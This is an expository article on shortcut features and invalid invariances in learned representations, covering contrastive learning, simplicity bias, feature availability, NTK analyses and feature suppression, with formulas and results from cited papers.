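# Shortcut features and invalid invariances in learned representations

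## What are shortcut features and invalid invariances?

A shortcut feature is a cue in the input that predicts the right answer in a neural network's training data but stops predicting it when conditions change. The usual example is grass in photographs of cows. Most of these photographs show pasture, so a network can score well on "cow" by detecting grass, then fail on a cow standing on a beach. An invalid invariance is the opposite fault, in which the network treats two inputs as the same although some task requires telling them apart. For example, an encoder might give a red car and a yellow car the same internal description, which makes it unsuitable for sorting cars by colour. Both faults concern which information a network keeps from its input and which it discards, and trying to remove one can produce the other.

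### Representations and how to train them

The encoder is the part of a network, usually by far the largest, that turns an input such as a photograph into a fixed-length list of numbers called the representation. In ResNet-50, a common image network, the representation has 2,048 entries. A much smaller component then computes the answer from the representation. Because training an encoder takes a lot of computation, people reuse one encoder for many purposes. A downstream task is any task that somebody solves with a representation trained for something else.

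To find out what information a representation contains, researchers freeze the encoder's parameters and train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its output. The probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the representation's entries. If the probe is accurate, the information is present in an easily readable form. Poor accuracy is ambiguous, because the information may be missing or may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

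Labels are also expensive, so much representation learning does without them. One way is contrastive learning, and *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes a widely used version called SimCLR. SimCLR makes two views of each photograph by applying random augmentations to it twice. Augmentations are changes that the designer assumes won't alter the right answer. SimCLR combines a random resized crop, which cuts out part of the image and rescales it to a fixed size, with random colour distortion and random blur. Training pulls the vectors for two views of the same photograph together and pushes the vectors for different photographs apart.

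The loss that expresses this goal is InfoNCE. The name dates from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), and Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026), in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, still describe it as the standard contrastive objective. In their notation, slightly simplified:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}[\log p], \qquad p = \frac{e^{s(u,v_0)/\tau}}{e^{s(u,v_0)/\tau} + e^{s(u,v_1)/\tau} + \dots + e^{s(u,v_K)/\tau}}$$

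Here $u$ and $v_0$ are the vectors for two views of the same input. The vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$ are the $K$ negatives, which come from views of other inputs. The function $s$ is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number, and lowering it gives more weight to the closest negatives. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and random views.

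The fraction $p$ is the probability of picking the true partner $v_0$ from $K+1$ candidates. It is $1/(K+1)$ when all similarities are equal, and the loss approaches 0 as $p$ approaches 1. $K$, the number of negatives, reached 16,382 per pair in the largest batches that Chen and colleagues used. In SimCLR, the vectors in the formula are the outputs of the projection head, a small network added on top of the encoder during training. After training, engineers discard the head and use the encoder's output for downstream tasks.

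The formula includes neither labels nor a later task, so assumptions about what to ignore come mainly from the choice of augmentations. If colour changes at random between views, recording colour in the vector makes views of the same input harder to match, so training tends to remove it.

### Invariance, and what counts as a nuisance

Write $f$ for the encoder, $x$ for an input and $g$ for a transformation such as a quarter turn, so that $gx$ is the turned input. The encoder is invariant to $g$ if

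$$f(gx) = f(x)$$

and equivariant to $g$ if

$$f(gx) = g\,f(x).$$

In the equivariant case, the $g$ on the right acts on the output, so the output changes in a known way that matches the change in the input. For example, a network that outlines a tumour in a scan should be equivariant to rotation, so that if the scan is rotated, the outline rotates with it. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same.

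Trained networks rarely satisfy the first equation exactly, and people often say "invariance" when they mean low sensitivity. Soatto and Chiuso (2014) point out this loose usage in *Visual Representations* and give an example of how insensitivity can discard information. If an image is rotated about its centre through every angle and the results are averaged, the average no longer depends on the rotation, but it consists of concentric circles from which nobody could reconstruct the original. They add that such an average may still contain all the information needed for some classification tasks.

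Whether a variable is a nuisance depends on the task. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance for a task $y$ as a variable $n$ that affects the input and satisfies $I(y;n)=0$. Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. If the task is to tell cars from birds, and both come in the same range of colours, then colour is a nuisance and an encoder can drop it without losing anything the task needs. The same encoder would fail at sorting red cars from yellow ones, because colour determines the label in that task.

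The red and yellow cars come from Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, who object that contrastive methods fix a set of invariances before anybody knows the downstream task. Rotation raises the same problem. Ignoring it may help with aerial photographs, which have no natural top, but a program that has to work out which way up to display a picture needs it. (Theoretical work on augmentation has its own words for the split: content for what augmentations leave fixed, style for what they may change.)

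Xiao and colleagues used linear probes to measure how much orientation information an encoder loses when random rotation is added to its training augmentations. They trained encoders with MoCo, another contrastive method, on about 125,000 images from 100 categories of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. A probe then had to identify which of four rotations an image showed, where guessing scores 25%. It reached 61.1% on the ordinary encoder and 43.3% on the one trained with random rotation, so the added invariance removed a good deal of the orientation information, though far from all of it. It also slightly reduced accuracy on the 100 object categories, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

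The projection head may partly explain why an encoder retains information about transformations it was trained to be invariant to. Chen and colleagues added rotation to SimCLR's augmentations, then trained small nonlinear networks to predict the rotation. These networks were 67.6% accurate when given the encoder's output, but only 25.6% accurate, close to chance, when given the head's output. In that experiment, at least, the pressure towards invariance acted most strongly on the projection head, which is discarded after training.

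### Shortcut features and core features

The name "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020). The problem was already known by other names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture.

In their toy example, a small, fully connected network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy falls to chance when the objects appear elsewhere, because it learned location and ignored shape. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) all distinguish the two classes in the training data, so only images in which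 these cues disagree can show which one the network uses. Networks tend to use whichever cue is easiest to learn.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut feature as one that helps on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails under distribution shift, when the test data differ systematically from the training data. In this example, shape is the core feature because it predicts the answer wherever the object is. Location determines the answer completely in the training images, but when the objects are in random positions, it has zero mutual information with the answer and so meets Achille and Soatto's condition for a nuisance.

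Geirhos and colleagues cite a medical example of the same pattern. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token that appears on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

### Two errors and how they interact

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define both faults by comparing a classifier with an oracle, such as a human judge, whose answer counts as correct. A classifier is too sensitive if a change to the input alters its answer but not the oracle's, and too invariant if a change alters the oracle's answer but not the classifier's.

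| | Sensitive to what it should ignore | Insensitive to what it should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the input | Irrelevant to the task | Relevant to the task |
| Correct answer | Stays the same | Changes |
| Network's output | Changes | Stays the same |
| Typical source | A shortcut feature | An invalid invariance |
| Example | A cow on a beach is no longer "cow" | Red and yellow cars look identical |

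Invalid invariances also occur in ordinary classifiers trained with labels. Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can run in reverse. They combined the class scores of one image with all the information about a second image that the classifier had left unused, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but all 1,000 of its class scores were exactly those of the first. A search for such images exposed the same failure in ResNet-152, a conventional network. Shortcut features can also lead to invalid invariances because, as Geirhos and colleagues note, relying on one set of features makes a network insensitive to the rest. For example, a network that recognizes cows by the grass around them might be insensitive to changes in the cow itself.

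Removing a shortcut can create an invalid invariance, as colour distortion in SimCLR shows. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues found that colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart. They conjectured that a network trained only on crops could match views by colour without learning general features. Random colour distortion prevents this, and increasing its strength eightfold raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6% to 63.2%. But it also trains the network to ignore colour, which is the only property that distinguishes red cars from yellow ones.

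Something similar happens with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters to cause a mistake. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true label but not the prediction. This trade-off may not be inevitable. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a tension between excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance, but also argues, on formal and empirical grounds, that data augmentation may help with both.

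### The dispute over what a shortcut is

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, still find no unified formal definition of shortcut features six years after Geirhos and colleagues' article. They compare three lines of work. The first follows Geirhos and colleagues in defining shortcuts by high accuracy on familiar data and failure when the data distribution shifts. The second counts any feature whose correlation with the label is non-causal, and the third counts features that small adversarial perturbations can break. Li and colleagues call these definitions complementary, but they can classify the same feature differently.

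Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give a good example of a correlation that fails the causal test but passes the predictive one. The phase of the moon drives both the tides and the brightness of the night. A model that predicts tides from night-time light might do fairly well because the correlation is stable, even though it isn't causal.

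Li and colleagues propose a comparative measure of shortcut bias. In Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, the task is to say whether a digit is below five. The measure uses pairs of images that differ in colour but have the same answer, and pairs that share a colour but have different answers. A model that relies entirely on colour wrongly separates every pair of the first kind and wrongly merges every pair of the second, so its shortcut bias is 1. A model that relies entirely on the digit scores 0.

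This definition works well when somebody has already named the two features, but it is very broad as a general definition. Li and colleagues prove that if a core feature exists, any model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut feature relative to it. However, they allow a feature to be any two-valued function of the input, including the model's own faulty output, so almost every error counts as a shortcut, even one that follows no recognisable cue.

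Researchers are still introducing new definitions of shortcuts, and their terms vary. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (October 2026) defined a shortcut for robots that follow spoken or written instructions as acting on a visual cue that accompanied the instruction in training, instead of on the instruction. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) list shortcuts, dataset biases, group robustness and simplicity bias as names researchers have used when studying spurious correlations.

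Bell and Wang surveyed 287 papers to see what researchers meant in practice by "spurious". The most common reason for calling a feature spurious was failure to generalise (44% of papers), followed by irrelevance to the task (36%), harmfulness (28%) and unlikeness to human judgement (18%); a paper could give several reasons. Only 4% used a causal definition. Bell and Wang also criticise the generalisation criterion because researchers rarely specify which new conditions a feature must generalise to, and no feature generalises to all of them. Geirhos and colleagues concede something similar when they write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

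*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines a spurious feature relative to a pair of distributions, as one that adds information about the target beyond the core feature in training but not in deployment. The paper's models predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given function. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching those values without reordering them cannot change the right prediction. Invariance to stretching is therefore provably valid, which is unusual; a designer who picks augmentations for photographs has no such proof. Yet on stretched functions, the $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of a model with access to all the standard features fell from 0.85 to 0.23, while that of a model restricted to features that stretching cannot affect stayed at 0.45.

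## Why do networks learn shortcut features?

Training with labels adjusts a network's parameters to lower its average error on the training examples. This error depends only on the network's answers, not on the cues it used to reach them. In the training data, grass predicts cows and a hospital's metal token predicts pneumonia, so a network can lower its error by detecting either one. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error, which strengthens these detectors. This explains why networks learn shortcuts, but not why they often fail to learn the features of the cow itself as well.

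Part of the reason is that an example contributes little to training once the network fits it well. Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and the sign of the network's output $f(x)$ is its answer. The margin $m = y f(x)$ is positive when the answer is right and large when the network is also confident. The usual logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Its slope has size $1/(1+e^{m})$, which scales the example's effect on the parameters and falls from 0.5 at margin 0 to about 0.007 at margin 5. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, applies this reasoning to the cow on grass, where the photograph does little to teach the network about the cow once the network can answer confidently from the grass. Only exceptions such as a cow on a beach still have a large effect, and the training set contains few of them.

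The cue that a network learns first has a lasting advantage, and much of the research on shortcuts is about why networks learn some cues before others.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple functions. Researchers had mostly used it to explain why networks do well on new data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined it precisely and showed how it can do harm. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, and four if the two classes alternate along the line in five slabs.

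In one of Shah and colleagues' synthetic datasets, each example has 50 coordinates. The first separates the classes with a single cut, and the other 49 are five-slab features. Every coordinate predicts the label perfectly by itself. To find out which ones a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a coordinate's values among the examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the first coordinate reduced accuracy to 50%, or chance. Shuffling all the others made no difference, so the networks had become invariant to those 49 features.

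They then made the simple coordinate less reliable by placing a tenth of the examples in a narrow band where its value is unrelated to the label. That coordinate alone now allowed at most 95% accuracy, while the slab features still allowed 100%. The networks still relied only on the simple coordinate. Simplicity bias can therefore reduce accuracy even on test data from the same distribution as the training data, where shortcuts normally do no harm.

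The image version of this experiment has become a standard test. Shah and colleagues stacked handwritten digits from MNIST above small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. They trained networks on 50,000 of these pictures to tell the two classes apart. Either half of the picture is enough to identify the class, but the networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle. Neither ensembles (several networks whose answers are combined) nor adversarial training, which adds deliberately perturbed inputs, fixed this. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports a similar result for a version that uses all the CIFAR-10 labels, in which a ResNet-18's predictions agreed with the digits about 99% of the time.

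The stacked pictures are an extreme case, since the digit is very easy to learn and always predicts the label. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same thing happens in ordinary data.

Yunis found a way to make a network use the vehicles. The method relies on the singular vectors of a weight matrix, which are input directions ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. Yunis takes the top few to be the features that a layer has learned. After training a small network in the normal way, Yunis stores the top three directions of each layer as the columns of a matrix $V$, restarts from fresh weights, and removes those directions from every update:

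$$\nabla W \leftarrow \nabla W\,(I - VV^{\top})$$

Here $W$ is a layer's weight matrix, $\nabla W$ is its gradient and $I$ is the identity matrix. $V$ gains three directions after each round of training, so the next network has to solve the task without the directions that earlier networks relied on most.

To test which half of the picture each network relied on, Yunis swapped either the digits or the vehicles between the classes in the test pictures. In the first rounds, swapping the digits produced almost 100% errors and swapping the vehicles changed nothing. In late rounds, swapping the vehicles produced more than 60% errors. Error on unswapped test pictures also rose, because vehicles are harder to recognise than digits. The late networks had mostly lost access to the easier cue rather than learned to combine the two, since images of their first-layer directions show little left of the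 digits except fine detail.

The method did not carry over to larger image networks. Yunis trained linear probes for a new task on ensembles of ten networks. Ensembles produced by blocking directions reached 30.4% accuracy, against 29.8% for ensembles whose networks differed only in their random starting weights. Two networks can use different directions for the same information, so forcing the directions apart does not necessarily add new information. Penalising similarity between the representations worked better for images but did not improve language modelling. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) had earlier tested a penalty called the Feature Reconstruction Regularizer on a ten-class version of the stacked pictures.

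### Predictivity and availability

The number of pieces in a boundary is only one thing that makes a cue easy to use. A cue can also be easy to use because it is large, bright or repeated many times in the same image. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, use "availability" for how easily a network can extract a feature and "predictivity" for how reliably the feature indicates the label. Earlier experiments often varied the two together.

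They separated the two with artificial data. Each example starts as two numbers, a shortcut $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. The predictivity of a feature is the probability that its sign matches the label. The network's input is

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and the amplifications $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ control availability. Multiplying a feature by 64 adds no information about the label. A statistically optimal classifier would ignore the change.

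Because the two features are correlated, even the optimal classifier relies on the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance, on a scale from −1 to 1. Li and colleagues' measure of the same name has no such baseline. When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature even when the shortcut was less predictive. Deeper networks had more shortcut bias. Networks without nonlinear activation functions had little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to introduce it.

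Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in images. They drew a circle and a square, each with a colour that helped predict the label, and varied their sizes. ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was the less reliable predictor. This suggests that backgrounds make effective shortcuts partly because they usually cover more pixels than the object does.

For a more natural test, they used Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds shown against land or water backgrounds. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and made the background gradually more predictive. Accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier, so the network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour all raised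 accuracy on the mismatched pictures, even though none of these changes made the background less predictive in the training set.

Availability is a useful concept, but it can become circular, since any feature that a network prefers could be called "available". Hermann and colleagues avoid this in their artificial data by fixing the amplification in advance. In Waterbirds, they first infer from the network's behaviour that the background is more available, then get independent evidence from the size and colour manipulations.

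### A proof that the shortcut comes first

These experiments compare networks after training. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow the competition between an easy cue and a harder one from the first training step. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the usual form of gradient descent and estimates each step from a random batch of examples.

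In their model, an input is a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is $y = -x_1x_2$, which is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ alone predicts the label, so a network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label in most examples (the majority group) and has the opposite sign in the remaining fraction $\lambda$ (the minority group). The other numbers are noise.

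The network has one hidden layer of $p$ units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\, w_j \cdot x)$$

Unit $j$ has input weights $w_j$ and an output weight $a_j$, and is active only if $w_j \cdot x$ is positive. LaBonte and Muthukumar track two parts of $w_j$ during training: the weight on the shortcut, $w_{\text{sp}}$, and the component that detects the XOR pattern, $w_{\text{sig}}$.

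Training begins with a very short phase in which $w_{\text{sp}}$ takes the same sign as $a_j$ in every unit. The shortcut is correlated with the label on its own, so the gradient pushes $w_{\text{sp}}$ toward the sign of $a_j$ regardless of the unit's other weights. Because $w_{\text{sp}}$ starts out tiny, it soon flips if its initial sign is wrong.

Both parts then grow. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their changes per step are about

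$$\Delta |w_{\text{sp}}| \approx \eta\,(|w_{\text{sp}}| + \theta), \qquad \Delta \|w_{\text{sig}}\| \lesssim \eta\,(\|w_{\text{sig}}\| + \theta/\sqrt{d})$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and $\theta$ is the initial size of a unit's weights. Each part grows in proportion to its current size, like money at compound interest. But the shortcut also receives a regular deposit that is about $\sqrt{d}$ times larger. The XOR component gets so little because it helps only on inputs where the noise leaves the unit close to its threshold, so that the XOR pattern can decide whether the unit is active. Those inputs are rare at the start. By the end of this phase, the network's answer is simply the sign of the shortcut on almost every input.

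The last phase takes up most of the training time, and during it the shortcut slows the growth of the XOR component. Margins are close to $+\bar\gamma$ in the majority group and $-\bar\gamma$ in the minority group, where $\bar\gamma$ is half the average of $w_{\text{sp}}^2$ over the units. As $\bar\gamma$ rises, the majority examples' pull on the weights shrinks roughly as $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, as explained at the start of this section, and the growth of $w_{\text{sig}}$ shrinks with it. The minority examples, which the network gets wrong, still pull at full strength but are too few to matter.

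LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that this continues for about as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. At that point, as $d$ grows, accuracy tends to 100% in the majority group and to 0% in the minority group, where the shortcut fails, even though the network has enough capacity and data to learn the right rule.

The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer and small initial weights, trained on a large batch of fresh examples at every step. Most importantly, it requires $\lambda$ to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so that the minority share vanishes as the inputs get longer. Only the last phase needs this condition. If $\lambda$ stays fixed, the shortcut stops growing at $\bar\gamma = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, where the minority's pull balances the majority's. In simulations with 100-number inputs and a large enough $\lambda$, the shortcut weight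 first rose and then shrank, and several units learned XOR from around step 500. The network ended with separate groups of units for the two features and never fully lost the shortcut.

In a simplified model with one unit, the delay depends strongly on the share of exceptions. After the shortcut levels off, $w_{\text{sig}}$ grows at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. This rate is 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so the XOR feature takes more than four times as long to catch up in the second case. With a realistic share of exceptions, the shortcut may therefore only delay learning of the core feature, and the outcome depends partly on how long training lasts. LaBonte and Muthukumar call their evidence for this case preliminary.

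### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

In the XOR model the shortcut wins because it is simpler. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that a shortcut can also win simply because more examples contain it. The NTK, or neural tangent kernel, is a function of two inputs that measures how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other:

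$$k(x,x') = \nabla_\omega f(x)\cdot\nabla_\omega f(x')$$

Here $\nabla_\omega f(x)$ lists how the output at $x$ responds to each parameter. In an infinitely wide network the kernel stays constant during training, so the training dynamics can be solved. With squared-error loss, the remaining error splits into independent patterns, the kernel's eigenfunctions. The part belonging to eigenfunction $i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\kappa_i t}$, where $t$ is training time and $\kappa_i > 0$ is its eigenvalue. The network therefore learns patterns with larger eigenvalues first.

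Lim and colleagues calculate the eigenvalues for a linear network, one without activation functions, whose kernel is just the dot product of the two inputs. They assume that the data form round clusters. Cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the examples and has centre $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. In a biased dataset, the examples that contain the shortcut make up the large clusters and the exceptions make up the small ones. If the centres are at right angles to one another, the eigenvalue for the direction of cluster $k$ is

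$$\kappa_k = S + \pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2, \qquad S = \sum_i \pi_i\sigma_i^2$$

so for centres of equal length, the network learns the directions of larger clusters sooner.

That explains the shortcut's speed but not its influence after training has finished, since a network that trains for long enough learns the slow patterns too. Lim and colleagues' second result covers this. For the linear function that minimises squared error, the size of the weight on direction $k$ is

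$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{S + \pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}$$

Suppose two clusters have centres of length 1, and one contains 45% of the examples and the other 5%. If the average variance $S$ is 0.5, their weights are 0.47 and 0.09, a fivefold difference. If $S$ is 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.980, which are nearly equal even though the network learned the larger cluster's direction almost nine times as fast. Variance within the clusters makes the early advantage permanent, because a large weight on a noisy direction adds error to every example and so reduces the total error only if many examples benefit.

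This seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues, who used the same kind of kernel to argue that linear networks have no availability bias and that networks with ReLU units (the $\max(0,\cdot)$ units of the XOR model) do. Their theorem concerns two features with amplifications $a_1$ and $a_2$ and class means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, where a larger mean implies higher predictivity. A ReLU network favours the more amplified feature whenever

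$$(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1 - a_2) > 0$$

which always holds if the features are equally predictive and differ in amplification. But the two papers vary different things. Hermann and colleagues change how strongly a feature appears in each input, whereas Lim and colleagues change how many inputs contain it. Hermann and colleagues also assume that the variance is very small, and as Lim and colleagues point out, their own effect on the final weights disappears under that assumption.

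Another limitation of Hermann and colleagues' theorem is that it gives the direction of the bias but little idea of its size. It compares how sensitive the network is to each feature's amplification, and the two sensitivities first differ at the ninth derivative. The theorem also uses a quadratic approximation of the ReLU kernel. The evidence that the bias is large enough to matter comes from their experiments.

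Lim and colleagues also use their result to challenge Puli and colleagues (2023), who traced shortcut learning to the tendency of the logistic loss to keep increasing the margins. One remedy penalises large outputs to prevent this. Lim and colleagues prove for linear networks that as the penalty becomes very strong, the relative weights approach those of the squared-error solution, which still favours large clusters, so the tendency to increase margins can't be the only cause of shortcut learning.

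Their theory covers linear networks, data in round clusters and, for the result about speed, infinite width. To test it beyond these conditions, they used a pre-trained ResNet-18 to measure how closely different labellings of the training images lined up with the kernel's top eigenvectors. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, a "shortcut labelling" lined up better than the true labels did. However, they had found the shortcut labellings by looking at the network's predictions, so the comparison started with a labelling that the network was known to be biased towards. A cleaner test used digits with a small corner patch correlated with the label. As the patch grew from one pixel across to seven, its alignment with the top eigenvectors increased.

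### Feature suppression in contrastive learning

Networks can learn shortcut features in contrastive learning even though there are no labels for a cue to be spuriously correlated with. Any property that differs between images and survives the augmentations helps the network match two views of an image. One such property may be enough to match them, which is how feature suppression arises.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, define what it means for an encoder to suppress a feature. Suppose that independent features, such as colour and shape, generate each image. An encoder suppresses shape if its representations have the same distribution whatever the shape is, so that nobody could infer the shape from the representation. It distinguishes shape if images with different shapes never share a representation. Many encoders lie between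 these two extremes.

Their Proposition 1 concerns InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss, in the limit of infinitely many negatives. Apart from a constant, the loss then becomes

$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}\log \mathbb{E}\, e^{f(x^+)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are two views of one image, $x^-$ is a view of another, and the encoder's output $f$ always has length 1. The first term is smallest when both views have the same representation. The second is smallest when the representations of different images spread evenly over the sphere of unit vectors. Robinson and colleagues assume that each feature is itself spread evenly over such a sphere. They prove that for any feature, one encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it both reach the lowest possible loss.

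An encoder that outputs only the colour feature gives both views the same vector and spreads the images evenly, so no encoder can do better. An encoder that outputs only the shape feature does equally well. Suppression can therefore occur even at the optimum, and further optimisation need not cure it. However, the proposition only shows that both kinds of solution exist. Which one training finds depends on the network and the optimiser. The proposition also assumes evenly spread features, and the features of real images are much less regular.

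Robinson and colleagues looked for the effect in Trifeature, whose images vary in colour, shape and texture with ten values of each, and in STL-digits, which places copies of an MNIST digit on top of STL10 photographs of objects. Using SimCLR with various settings, they trained 33 encoders on Trifeature and 7 on STL-digits, then fitted linear probes for each feature. Encoders with lower contrastive loss were better at colour and digits but worse at shape, texture and object recognition. These are correlations across training settings, and seven encoders is a small sample, but they are a reason not to judge a representation's quality by its contrastive loss.

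Making the matching task harder, either by lowering the temperature $\tau$ or by choosing negatives that resemble the image, changes which features the encoder learns. On Trifeature, encoders trained on an easy task represented colour well but shape and texture badly, while those trained on a hard task represented shape and texture better and colour worse.

Proposition 2 helps to explain this exchange. If an image's other view and all the negatives share its value of some feature, such as colour, then every encoder that minimises the limiting loss suppresses that feature. To minimise the loss, the encoder has to spread the representations of red images evenly over the whole sphere, and do the same for blue images. The two distributions are then identical, which is the definition of suppression. Real hard negatives share a feature only approximately, so the proposition describes an extreme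 that hard tasks only approach.

Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification to avoid sacrificing one feature for another. During training, it moves the negatives' vectors slightly towards the image's own vector and the matching view's vector slightly away, which weakens the features the encoder currently uses to distinguish the matching view from the negatives. The encoder trains on both the modified and original vectors, which encourages it to learn additional features without dropping the old ones. Robinson and colleagues report less feature suppression and better results on photographs and medical images.

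### Why training finds the suppressing solution

If good and bad encoders can have the same loss, something other than the loss must determine which one training finds. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, argue that it is simplicity bias. They analyse a linear encoder with the spectral contrastive loss, a close relative of InfoNCE, and assume that gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest weights. This assumption is common, but they acknowledge that researchers still dispute it for problems of this type.

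Xue and colleagues' first result on suppression covers the case where the representation has too few entries to hold every feature. The solution with the smallest weights then keeps the features along which examples vary most and drops the others. If the object's class is not among the most variable features, the encoder retains nothing about it, even though another solution with the same loss would have kept it. A larger representation should therefore help. To test this, they added an extra channel of random bits to CIFAR-10 images. The bits identify an image but carry no information about its content. With a very narrow ResNet-18, probe accuracy on the ten-way labels was 34.4%. It rose to 72.0% when they made the network 16 times as wide, and to 76.7% when they doubled the width again.

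Xue and colleagues' second result shows that a larger representation does not always help. It assumes that so many irrelevant features exist that almost every training image has its own, and that the augmentations slightly disturb the class feature but leave the irrelevant ones intact. Under these conditions, the smallest-weight solution ignores the class however large the representation is. They use the result to explain an experiment in which digits appeared on colourful photographic backgrounds. Without colour distortion among the augmentations, the backgrounds could suppress the digits, and enlarging the representation did not solve the problem.

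Labels do not necessarily prevent an encoder from losing features this way. In supervised contrastive learning, the encoder pulls together all images of one class and so treats every difference within the class as a nuisance. Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 this way on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100 and regularly tested how well a linear probe could recover the 100 finer classes. Accuracy on the finer classes rose for about 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and then fell, so the encoder had learned the finer distinctions and then discarded them. Accuracy on the broad classes never dropped. Combining the supervised and unsupervised losses raised final accuracy on the finer classes from 26.1% to 41.4%.

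### Cues from the way pairs are built

Sometimes the procedure that produces the training pairs creates the shortcut. SimCSE, a 2021 method for training sentence encoders, obtains two views of a sentence by running it through the network twice. The views differ only because dropout switches off a random selection of units each time. They therefore always have the same length, while most other sentences in the batch are longer or shorter. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021) argued in *ESimCSE* that the encoder learns to use length as a cue and then overrates the similarity of unrelated sentences of the same length.

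The remedy was to repeat a few randomly chosen words in one of the two copies, which changes its length but barely changes its meaning. Together with a larger supply of negatives, this improved the average correlation with human similarity ratings by about two percentage points for BERT-base, a standard language encoder. Because the gain reflects both changes, it doesn't measure the effect of the length cue alone.

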